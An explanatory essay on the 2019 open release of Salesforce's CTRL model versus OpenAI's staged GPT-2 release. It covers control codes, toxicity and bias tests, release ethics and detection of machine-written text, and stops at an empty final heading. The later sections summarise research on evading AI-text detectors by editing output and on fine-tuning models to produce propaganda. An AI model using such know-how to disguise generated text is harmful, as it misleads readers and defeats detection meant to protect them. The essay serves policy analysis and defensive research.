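# Salesforce's 2019 release of the CTRL language model and the case against withholding GPT-2

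## The GPT-2 and CTRL releases of 2019

In September 2019, the research arm of the business software company Salesforce published CTRL (Conditional Transformer Language model), a text-generating program. Anyone could download the complete model and run it. The AI laboratory OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of its own text generator, GPT-2, because it feared that people would misuse it. The two models were close in size and did much the same thing, so comparing them is a fairly clean way to examine when developers should publish a potentially harmful model, a question AI researchers had only just begun to argue about.

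Salesforce's researchers explained the release in four places: the paper on CTRL, a companion paper by three of its five authors, a company blog post, and the README (the introductory page) of the online code repository. Their arguments differ from one text to another, and only the companion paper directly criticises OpenAI's decision.

### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and can therefore generate text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the standard formulation. Suppose a text x consists of the pieces x₁ to xₙ, which are words or fragments of words. Then

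p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given everything before it. A program that can estimate these probabilities can also write by drawing a next piece according to them, adding it to the text, and repeating. To train such a program, researchers run it over a large body of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually come next.

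Those learned numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and CTRL has 1.63 billion of them. Salesforce's *ctrl* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers them as a single 6.55-gigabyte file, or about four bytes per number. Producing the file took roughly two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, but anyone with a decent internet connection can copy it. Whoever has the file can run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour.

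An open release here means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. Such a release is effectively irreversible. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a developer who keeps the weights and offers access through a hosted service can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. None of these measures works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. The developer can take down the original download page, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that determined users can still find copies that others have stored or rehosted, and nobody can make them install a later fix. Salesforce never tried to withdraw CTRL, and the file was still on Hugging Face in 2025, more than five years after the first upload.

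A laboratory cannot take back a model once it has published it, which is a reason to wait and publish later, provided that somebody learns something in the meantime. That reason is much weaker if another group is about to publish an equivalent model, and in 2019 nobody was sure how soon that would happen.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text, which OpenAI collected from 8 million web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. GPT-2 could sometimes write coherently for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable. Its errors included describing fires burning under water.

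The post lists four malicious uses that OpenAI could foresee:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing

People could already do all of these by hand. OpenAI's concern was that a program of this kind would make them cheap, and so let a few people do them on a large scale. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, together with a technical paper and the code for generating text from the model. It kept back the three larger versions, the training code and the data. (Older texts give the two smallest versions as 117 and 345 million parameters; OpenAI later corrected these counts to 124 and 355 million.)

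OpenAI did not expect to keep the technology to itself, writing in the same post that some researchers had the skill to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. It hoped to limit the number of organisations able to do so at first, and to give AI researchers more time to discuss what such systems would mean. It also wanted governments to start measuring how AI was spreading. It called the decision an experiment, adding that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to return to the subject in six months.

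The February post gave no timetable for releasing the other versions. In a May update, OpenAI said it would stage the release, publishing the smaller models first and using the time between releases to study the models' properties and the effects of each step. It released the 355M version with that update. OpenAI judged this version less risky than the full model and thought that many groups could already train something similar. It also gave researchers a portion of the training data and a large collection of GPT-2 output for work on detecting machine-written text. It shared the two largest versions only with selected partners.

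OpenAI's follow-up post of 20 August, *GPT-2* (2019), accompanied the 774M version. By then four outside institutions were working with the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at uses by extremists. The University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. OpenAI released the full 1.5B version on 5 November, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported the release the same day.

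When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it summarised the findings of the previous nine months. Participants in a Cornell survey gave text from the 1.5B version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774M version and 6.07 for the 355M version. The small gain over the 774M version made OpenAI more willing to release the 1.5B version. Middlebury researchers showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

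OpenAI also found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions, but this finding applies mostly to amateurs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they searched largely by watching public forums, where they saw people discuss misuse but no sign of them building anything. They acknowledge that a government or a well-organised criminal group would be much harder to spot.

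Several other developers had meanwhile followed OpenAI's lead in withholding models. According to OpenAI, AI21 Labs published only a 345M-parameter version of its text generator in August. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, and at first withheld its larger versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 but, according to Solaiman and colleagues, dropped the plan after talking to other researchers.

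On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. By the end of the month, two master's students at Brown University had put the weights of a full-size replica online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report that they rebuilt the 1.5B model for about $50,000 of cloud computing, with no earlier experience in language modelling. Their replica scored about as well as the original on most of the test texts they tried.

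### What Salesforce published

The CTRL paper appeared on 11 September 2019, seven months after the announcement of GPT-2, about three weeks after the release of its 774M version and about eight weeks before the release of the full model. The paper's main technical novelty was a set of control codes, labels such as "Reviews" or "Horror" that a user puts in front of the text to choose its domain, style or task.

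Salesforce released CTRL all at once rather than in stages. The README that Keskar and colleagues first posted offers two full-sized models for download, which have the same design but were trained on passages of different lengths, 256 or 512 tokens (pieces of text). Salesforce also released a program for generating text and another for source attribution, which ranks the training domains by how probable each makes a given passage. The release used BSD-3, a standard open-source licence that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the material, including for profit. The README applies the licence to "the code", but the Hugging Face page lists the model itself under it too. Salesforce consulted outside experts before the release and asked users to avoid certain harmful applications.

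More followed within days. The dated updates that Keskar and colleagues added to the README run as follows:

- **19 September:** a version that needs less memory and runs on more modest graphics processors
- **23 September:** experimental support for PyTorch, a widely used programming framework
- **25 September:** code for fine-tuning the model on the user's own data, and a smaller model with 36 layers instead of 48
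- **21 October:** inclusion in Hugging Face's software library, so that a single command starts the model
- **20 April 2020:** a model card, which is a short document on a model's intended uses and limitations

Salesforce's release order was nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. Its smaller model, whose text the developers called "markedly worse", came out two weeks after the large one, and the model card came out seven months after the large one, whereas OpenAI had a model card ready when it published the full GPT-2. Salesforce also supplied fine-tuning code, and fine-tuning is how the Middlebury researchers got GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. A capable programmer could have written such code without help, but supplying it made fine-tuning easier for everyone else, whatever their intentions.

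Salesforce never published CTRL's training data. The README states this and offers only tips and scripts for collecting similar material. The paper names the sources, which include Wikipedia in four languages, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, 45 Reddit forums, a large body of news, Amazon reviews, and OpenWebText, an outside reconstruction of the web pages used to train GPT-2. An outsider could therefore assemble a similar dataset, but not the same 140 gigabytes. OpenAI was slightly more open on this one point, because it published part of its data.

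| | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | CTRL (Salesforce) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest version | 1.5 billion parameters | 1.63 billion parameters |
| Training data | 40 GB | 140 GB |
| Open at first | 14 February 2019: 124M version, code for generating text | 11 September 2019: two full-sized models, code for generating text and for source attribution |
| Held back at first | 355M, 774M and 1.5B versions, training code, data | Training code, data |
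| Opened later | 355M version and part of the data (May 2019), 774M (20 August), 1.5B (5 November) | Fine-tuning code and 36-layer model (25 September 2019), model card (20 April 2020) |
| Not published | Most of the training data | All of the training data |

### "The largest publicly released language model to date"

The CTRL paper and Salesforce's blog post, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, both describe CTRL in these words. The claim was true, but its truth depended largely on the qualifier "publicly released".

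By August, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, about five times the size of CTRL. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* post announced the model and the publication of its code, but did not offer the weights. Repeating the work required hundreds of processors. The research paper, *Megatron-LM* (2019), appeared on 17 September and describes how to split a model too large for one processor's memory across several. Among models that an outsider could download and run, the closest in size to CTRL was the Brown students' replica of GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters. Keskar and colleagues knew of both NVIDIA's model and the replica, and cite them in their paper. The largest version of *Grover* (2019), which its developers had previously given only to people who filled in a form, became freely available on 17 September, six days after CTRL's release.

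CTRL had under 10% more parameters than the students' replica, and the difference came from its unusually large vocabulary. CTRL stores 1,280 numbers for each of about 250,000 words and word fragments, which adds up to 320 million parameters, a fifth of its total. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, which has 50,257 entries, CTRL would have had fewer than 1.4 billion parameters, making it smaller than the replica.

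CTRL's size does not show how good or how dangerous the model was. Keskar and colleagues demonstrate CTRL with samples of its text and do not test it against GPT-2 on common benchmarks, so the paper gives no basis for ranking the two. But by mid-September 2019, OpenAI was withholding a model no larger than ones already free to download. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

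CTRL did not hold the size record for long. By February 2020, Google had released the code and trained models of a larger system, T5. Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) presents it as a starting point for other researchers to extend. OpenAI, by contrast, released no further open-weight language model after GPT-2 until August 2025.

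## Control codes and what they do about misuse

CTRL was barely larger than models that anyone could already download, but unlike them it had control codes. The way the codes work and later tests offer little evidence that they limited misuse enough to make CTRL safe to publish, even though a model built for "controllable generation" sounds safer.

### How the codes work

An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. CTRL learns p(x|c), the probability of x given a control code c. The formula for an ordinary model still applies, except that the code now appears in every factor:

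p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) × p(x₂|x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Keskar and colleagues cut CTRL's training text into short sequences and put a code for the source in front of each one, such as "Wikipedia" for the English encyclopaedia, "Reviews" for Amazon reviews, and "Horror" for a Reddit forum of scary stories. Every sequence from a long book starts with the code "Books", so the code is always in the model's input when it predicts the next token. Nobody had to label the texts by hand, because the researchers already knew where each one came from.

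CTRL continues the same prompt differently under different control codes. Given the prompt "A knife" and the code Reviews, it wrote "is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a four-star rating and a customer's account of buying knives for her husband. Under Horror, it continued the same prompt with a passage about a screaming woman and a weeping spider. Users can also add further codes to the first. With no other prompt, Reviews followed by a rating of 1.0 produces a complaint, and a rating of 5.0 produces praise.

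Web addresses also work as codes. Keskar and colleagues left each web page's address at the start of its text, so CTRL learned how addresses relate to articles and can write articles for addresses that do not exist. The researchers made up a CNN address containing the date 20 September 2007 and a few words about the US president meeting the British prime minister. CTRL produced a news report from London in which George W. Bush and Tony Blair discuss Iraq at 10 Downing Street, with quotations from Blair. Changing the year to 2014 produced a story about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and changing it to 2018 produced one about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The model had learned only roughly who held office when. Blair had resigned in June 2007, and the 2018 story describes Trump and May meeting for the first time, although they had first met in January 2017.

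A skilled user can get similar results from a model without control codes by writing an opening that looks like a news report or a product review. With the codes, users don't have to learn which openings work. But CTRL does need a code. In the README, Keskar and colleagues tell users whose output is nonsense to check that they began with a valid one. They recommend Links, the code for general web pages, to anyone with no preference.

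### Ranking the sources of a text

Because each code stands for a known part of the training data, CTRL can also run the calculation in reverse, from a text to its likely domain. Source attribution does this with Bayes' rule:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) × p(c) / Σ p(x|c′) × p(c′)

Here p(c), the prior, is the probability of each domain before anyone looks at the text, and the sum runs over all the domains. Keskar and colleagues gave every domain the same prior because they found that using each domain's share of the training data favoured the large domains too heavily. With equal priors, p(c) cancels out, and the ranking depends only on p(x|c).

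Salesforce's program reports the result as perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, p(x|c) equals 1 divided by the nth power of the perplexity, so a lower perplexity means a more probable text. One of the README's examples is the sentence "I love God", with a perplexity of 55.7 under the code Christianity, 116.8 under Atheism and 133.6 under Confessions. If the program scores three tokens, one for each word, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 172,000 under Christianity, 1 in 1.59 million under Atheism and 1 in 2.39 million under Confessions. If these were the only domains, their shares would be about 85%, 9% and 6%, but the remaining domains would take a share as well. If the program scores only the last two words, the three shares are about 71%, 16% and 12%. The order is the same either way, but the degree of confidence depends a good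 deal on the number of tokens scored.

Atheism probably ranks second because people on an atheist forum often write about God, whatever they think of him, and CTRL has learned which words tend to occur where. Keskar and colleagues warn that CTRL often attributes contradictory statements to the same sources, since people dispute a claim in the same places where others make it.

The ranking is also fragile. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources are the Reddit forums unpopularopinion, conspiracy and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations comes first, followed by science and unpopularopinion, and conspiracy drops out. Salesforce explains in its blog post that the full stop makes the words a complete statement, whereas without it the sentence may continue. This sensitivity makes sense when predicting the next token, but it is a drawback when tracing claims.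 Some sources are also nearly tied. A one-sentence definition of anarchism has a perplexity of 34.45 under Wikipedia and 34.48 under News.

Salesforce makes a stronger claim for the method in its blog post than Keskar and colleagues do in the paper. According to the post, CTRL can predict which part of the training data "most influenced" a generated text. The calculation does not measure influence, which would require comparing CTRL with a model trained without the data in question. In the paper, Keskar and colleagues call attribution a descriptive tool and say that nobody should take it as a measure of truth. Attribution also does not identify a text's author, and it produces a ranking for any text, whether a person or a program wrote it.

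### Three meanings of control

A user may control a model by steering it towards the text they want. A developer may control it by limiting what it can produce, whatever the user wants. A society may control the technology's use through laws, norms and institutions. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the developer's limits "capability control" and ask that they hold even when someone deliberately tries to get round them.

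Control codes steer the model's output. Any user can use any code, and no code rules out any text, because the model always gives some probability to every possible next token. Steering also helps people who want to produce fakes. The invented CNN story, with its plausible dateline, real politicians and made-up quotations, took one line of typing. Users can also generate five-star reviews with the rating codes. OpenAI had put misleading news articles first on its list of foreseeable misuses, and CTRL made these somewhat easier to produce. *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text*, a later Salesforce post, acknowledges that malicious actors might use controllable generation to set political agendas and influence elections.

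In the CTRL paper, Salesforce's researchers presented control codes as a more intuitive interface between people and language models, and as a way to study what the model has learned from each source. They did not present the codes as a safeguard. The paper's ethics section covers outside review, an exercise in imagining misuse, a code of conduct and a plan for monitoring, but does not mention control codes.

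Salesforce comes closer to a safety claim in its blog post, where it says it hopes to "provide methods for mitigating potential negative consequences" by releasing the model. It does not say that the codes are those methods, and when it returns to misuse later, it writes about giving researchers a model to study. But it uses "control" for both a user's choice of style and the effort to "control, understand, and combat" harmful uses, so someone reading quickly could easily confuse the two.

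### Toxicity and bias under different codes

The codes might still reduce accidental harm. A well-meaning user could pick the code of a fairly polite domain, such as Wikipedia, which might make offensive output less likely.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how often language models, including CTRL, produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, chosen to range from harmless to abusive, and cut each in half. Several language models then continued each first half 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. An automated scoring service, Perspective API, estimated how likely a reader was to find each continuation rude or disrespectful, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They ran CTRL once with the control code Links and once with Wikipedia.

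When the models wrote without a prompt, CTRL under the Wikipedia code was clearly less toxic than the others. Prompts removed most of that advantage. Given a harmless opening, CTRL produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 50% of prompts under the Links code and 44% under Wikipedia. If every attempt carried the same risk, 50% would correspond to just under 3% per attempt. With toxic openings, the figures rose to 85% under Links and 82% under Wikipedia. The smallest version of GPT-2, which has no control codes, scored 48% with harmless openings and 88% with toxic ones.

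Gehman and colleagues were surprised that a model they misleadingly described as "trained on just Wikipedia" did so badly. Both runs used the same weights, which had been trained on Reddit and the open web as well. The control code is a single token at the front, while the prompts averaged about twelve tokens, and the output depends on all of them. A prompt that reads like the start of an angry comment makes an angry ending more likely, even after the word "Wikipedia".

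*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied bias with prompts that suit the Wikipedia code much better. The prompts were 23,679 openings of six to nine words from Wikipedia, about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. CTRL continued them under the codes Wikipedia, Opinion (a debating forum) and Thoughts (a forum for passing ideas). Among other things, a classifier measured "regard", which is whether a text puts the person it describes in a good or bad light. The table gives the share of texts with negative regard. The prompts about men and women all concern actors.

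| | Men | Women | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 7.4% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 7.3% | 5.4% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| CTRL, Thoughts code | 8.8% | 6.7% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| CTRL, Opinion code | 10.8% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 33.2% |
| GPT-2 | 27.9% | 33.0% | 30.6% | 30.3% |

With the Wikipedia code, CTRL matched real Wikipedia text almost exactly on the prompts about actors, while GPT-2 did several times worse. This is the best evidence that choosing a code can help. But on the prompts sorted by race, the same code produced about twice the share of negative text found in the original articles, and the other two codes did slightly worse than GPT-2. The differences between African American and European American prompts were under one percentage point for every CTRL code. The choice of code apparently affects the overall tone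 much more than the difference between groups.

Both studies rely on automated judgments, which have biases. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. The models are also long out of date. Still, the results suggest that a polite code makes CTRL somewhat more polite in favourable conditions, and that the prompt can easily undo this effect.

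CTRL's codes identify a text's source, which is only a rough guide to whether the text is offensive. Gehman and colleagues tried the more direct approach of labeling the texts by toxicity, citing CTRL among their precedents. They put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label in front of each document in a sample, trained GPT-2 further on these documents, and then asked it for non-toxic text. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 44%. Further training on non-toxic documents alone, without labels, reduced it to 23%.

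Labels may work better if training includes them from the start. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used good and bad labels throughout a model's initial training and cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. But whoever runs the model still chooses the label, so someone who has the weights can ask for the bad text instead.

### Leaving things out of the model

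A limit that users cannot switch off so easily has to be in the model's weights, and Salesforce tried to build one in. According to the software agency DEV.co's summary of the model card by Keskar and colleagues, the developers removed undesirable sources from the training data and left out codes for Instagram and Twitter to make misuse harder. DEV.co also reports that they discouraged generating text without human supervision. Hugging Face staff adapted the card for the model's download page, where the editor xurantju added a notice in 2025 that the release is for research only.

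The selection was not very strict. Salesforce kept the code Conspiracy, named after the Reddit forum, and the code Links, whose data come from OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues examined a closely related version of that collection and found that at least 3% of its documents came from links shared on forums that Reddit had since banned or restricted. Leaving out Twitter also does not address fake news articles or fake product reviews, for which CTRL has ready-made codes.

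Fine-tuning is the harder problem. A user who wants a control code for Twitter can collect tweets, put a label in front of each and train CTRL on them with Salesforce's own fine-tuning software. In an experiment by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 initially had a 33% chance of writing at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts. Further training on toxic web documents raised this to 93%, and training on non-toxic ones lowered it to 9%. The experiment did not involve CTRL, but the two models work in much the same way, and there is no obvious reason to expect CTRL's filtering to withstand fine-tuning any better.

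*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that no method of limiting harmful text is perfect and that success often depends on how determined the user is. Filtering the data may therefore have kept some casual users from producing the worst material, but Salesforce did not assume that it would stop a serious adversary. When its researchers later built a detector for machine-written text, they tested it on generators they had fine-tuned on news articles and on speeches by Donald Trump, because they expected an adversary to retrain the model in the same way.

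## The arguments for releasing the model

Control codes could not make CTRL safe to publish, so the case for publishing it has to rest on other grounds. Salesforce's researchers gave three arguments. In the CTRL paper, they appealed to scientific openness and claimed that researchers regulate themselves badly. They used the second claim to criticize OpenAI in the companion paper. In the blog post, they argued that defenders need access to the model.

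### Openness as a default

Keskar and colleagues open their ethics section by stating that openness and replicability are central to science and "prima facie" favour publishing complete results. A prima facie reason is decisive unless stronger reasons outweigh it, so OpenAI could have accepted this premise and still withheld GPT-2. The premise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold a model, but it does not establish how strong their reasons must be.

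Whittlestone (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, points out the same conflict in the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of the declaration's principles is that AI research should stay open to everyone. Another is that restricting access is prudent when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. In 2019, researchers disagreed about how likely misuse was and how dangerous it would be.

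Replicability also fits poorly as a reason for this release, because repeating the CTRL experiment would require the training data, which Salesforce did not release. The weights allow people to check the published samples and run new tests, but they are not the "complete" results that the principle calls for. Scientists can also often confirm findings without full transparency, as *The dual use of research ethics committees*, an article on biosecurity, points out. A laboratory could, for instance, give a model to a few independent testers instead of publishing it.

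Cost is a better argument for openness. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) estimate in the companion paper, *Pretrained AI Models*, that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, whereas fine-tuning BERT, a smaller Google model, for a question-answering task cost about $3. Most universities cannot afford the larger sum, so they can study such models only if somebody releases them. Unfortunately, a release also gives propagandists an expensive model for free, leaving them to pay only for the fine-tuning.

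### Can researchers restrain themselves?

Keskar and colleagues also write that history has shown self-moratoriums, in which scientists voluntarily halt their own work, to be inadequate for technologies with many possible uses. They cite "Self-censorship is not enough", a 2012 article in *Nature* by the historian David Kaiser and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno. Varshney and colleagues explain more fully that research on nuclear reactions, recombinant DNA and mutant flu strains could benefit the public or do great harm, and that scientists in such fields have typically regulated themselves. Kaiser and Moreno doubt that even well-meaning scientists can "step outside the excitement and momentum of their own work" and judge its risks objectively.

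The companion paper adds that the problem is probably worse in AI, because much of the field competes on shared tests. AI researchers train models for a fixed set of tasks, score them on standard data and compare the scores on a public leaderboard, whereas genetic engineers were pursuing many different goals. In August 2019, human performance ranked fourth on the leaderboard of GLUE, a popular language test, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, was already available. Psychologists have found that people work hardest towards specific, challenging goals, and Varshney and colleagues expect rivals' scores to strengthen this effect. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether leaderboards make researchers worse at judging risk.

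Varshney and colleagues also argue that OpenAI had not stopped developing language models and had only limited the distribution of one result. Its announcement showed that the result was achievable, and they write that knowing this is often "a greater spur for future innovation than a detailed description" of the method. OpenAI may therefore have encouraged imitators while withholding the model from researchers who wanted to examine it. But this is a criticism of the publicity, and a laboratory that accepted it would announce less. Publishing the weights also shows what is possible, just as clearly as an announcement does.

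Using this history to justify a release has further problems. OpenAI wanted some months to study the model and let others prepare. It never declared a moratorium, and a delay can be useful even if a permanent halt would have failed. Voluntary restraint also has at least one case in its favour. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, describes the temporary ban on recombinant DNA research that biologists called for in the mid-1970s, before their conference at Asilomar. Many people regard the ban as a success, but the biologists acted partly because they feared that a public debate would bring crippling restrictions, so self-regulation may work better when the alternative is outside regulation.

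Most importantly, the argument about momentum applies to publishing as much as to withholding. Salesforce's researchers were excited about their work too, and they introduced CTRL as the largest publicly released language model. If researchers cannot judge the risks of their own work, neither OpenAI nor Salesforce should have had the final word, and the natural remedy is outside rules or review. Varshney and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion. They disclaim a strong normative position, recommend "deliberative and inclusive governance", and never argue that the failure of self-regulation requires open release. The CTRL paper links these two ideas more closely. It describes the researchers' consultation with outside experts as an alternative to self-governance, but Salesforce still made the decision itself.

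### The attempts to copy GPT-2

Other developers' behaviour in 2019 offers a small test of these claims. Connor Leahy, the Munich student who dropped his plan to publish a replica, did what Kaiser and Moreno thought people could hardly be expected to do, though only with advice from other researchers. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he trained the model for about a week on Google's AI chips, using a more powerful machine than OpenAI's. He published his code and instructions for rebuilding the dataset, but held back the full-sized weights, partly to help establish a norm for future releases. He was withholding less than it seemed, because the model performed significantly worse than the original, as he reported in an *Addendum* about its evaluation.

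Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown University released their replication of GPT-2. They reasoned that if they could rebuild the model, many others could too, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. However, copying GPT-2 was easy for them partly because they started from the code of the fake-news model Grover, which another team had already published.

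In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) want researchers to set aside the common argument that somebody else will publish anyway, and to ask instead which policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every laboratory can excuse its own release by saying that another laboratory would publish, even if all of them would rather wait.

Grover's developers also believed in openness. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, argued for publication in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, saying that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders learn from studying an attack. But the team released Grover in stages, holding back the larger versions for some months. A developer can accept most of Salesforce's reasoning and still see some use in a delay.

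Withholding a model like GPT-2 can delay access to the technology but cannot keep it scarce for long, because everyone else capable of copying the model would have to hold back too. One replica ended OpenAI's head start after about six months, and for the remaining two months or so OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere. The students' replica cost $50,000, but by June 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train from scratch, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

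### The comparison with information security

In its blog post, Salesforce compares language models to the tools of information-security research and argues that researchers need access to the models to expose and guard against malicious uses. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute this argument to Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, and note that he had earlier criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. By September he accepted that there were dangers and thought they made openness more important.

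In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. OpenAI borrowed from this practice when it called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software flaws holds. Publishing a flaw helps defenders if they can repair it and get the repair to everyone affected. With software they often can, since a programmer may need only a few weeks to write a patch that removes the flaw completely, and computers then install it automatically. Machine-written text exploits people's habit of trusting what they read, and no one can patch that habit. Warning the public may help a little, but it puts the work on readers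 and may lead them to distrust true information too.

Their other examples make the difficulty clearer. In one, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. In another, a computer-security researcher published a method in 2003 for working out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the customs of computer security in a field where repairs are slow and expensive.

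A release also helps some people more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe expect it to help most those who are skilled enough to use the published material but could not have produced it themselves. For model weights, these are people who can run a large model but cannot afford to train one. Some of them are attackers. The large internet platforms, which would do much of the defending, need the release less because they already employ AI researchers. Salesforce's argument is strongest for academic researchers on small budgets, who do need it.

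Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. They conclude only that publication will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and they leave out the other benefits of open science. They do not calculate the balance for CTRL, but they show that Salesforce could not simply borrow its conclusion from computer security and needed to identify a defence that the release would make possible.

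### Detecting machine-written text

In its blog post, Salesforce hoped that CTRL would advance research on automatically detecting machine-written text. In 2020, the company built a detector by further training RoBERTa, an openly available language model that reads text but is not designed to write it. The training data contained 250,000 documents by people and 250,000 by a language model. Text from fine-tuned generators was harder to detect, with accuracy ranging from 80.70% to 99.86%. Short texts were also harder to classify.

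The detector's performance on unfamiliar models gives less support to the case for releasing CTRL. A detector trained on GPT-2's output worked fairly well on text from CTRL, but one trained on CTRL's output worked poorly on text from GPT-2. Salesforce warns that good results on these two models may not carry over to others. Training a detector on output from several models did help it detect text from fine-tuned models, so another open model is of some use to defenders, though much less than a general defence would be.

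Even a highly accurate detector can work poorly in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags will be human-written.

Defenders also do not always need a model's weights. To train a detector, they mostly need examples of the model's output, which OpenAI had shared months before it released the full GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa was better at detecting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of equivalent size, which partly contradicts the Grover team's view that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. Weights become important when defenders want to test what happens after an attacker retrains the model. One of OpenAI's detectors fell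 to 76% accuracy after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

Three of CTRL's developers later worked out how far detection can go in principle. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treat it as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person wrote the text or that a particular model did. They fix the rate of false accusations and ask how often the best possible test will miss machine-written text. For a text of n tokens, the answer is roughly

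probability of a miss ≈ (lowest possible perplexity / model's perplexity)ⁿ

A perfect model of the language would have the lowest possible perplexity, which is above 1 because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty what people will write next. Suppose this minimum is 20. For a model with a perplexity of 22, the formula gives a miss rate of under 1% for 50 tokens. If an improved model reaches 20.5, the rate rises to about 29%, and the test needs about 200 tokens to bring it back below 1%. As models get closer to the minimum, detection requires ever longer texts, and with a perfect model it would fail at any length.

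The numbers in this example are invented, and the formula describes only how the error shrinks as texts get long. It also assumes a test that uses the exact probabilities of both human and machine text. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for human text, but anyone with the weights can compute them for machine text, so the mathematics gives open release some support. But it also implies that the defence will weaken as models improve. The proof covers particular models whose perplexity is known, and the researchers offer only a conjecture about future models in general.

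By 2026, the main difficulty in detecting generated text was editing. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) prove under simplified assumptions that reliable detection is possible only up to a sharp limit on editing, which depends on how far the model's word choices differ from those of the most similar human writer. If the model never makes a word more than 1.25 times as probable as that writer does, replacing a fifth of the words in the right way makes reliable detection impossible. Below that limit, a suitable test becomes increasingly reliable as the text gets longer.

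Li and colleagues also tried to make existing detectors more robust by limiting how much any single word can affect the result. This helped all seven detectors when human text replaced 20% of the machine's. With the replacements scattered at random and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of machine-written texts that Binoculars caught rose by 27 percentage points. The gains were often smaller against a wider range of disguises. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two openly available models assign to a text. Openness has therefore helped defenders as Salesforce hoped, but they need only some capable open models, not the release of every new one.

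### What OpenAI gained by waiting

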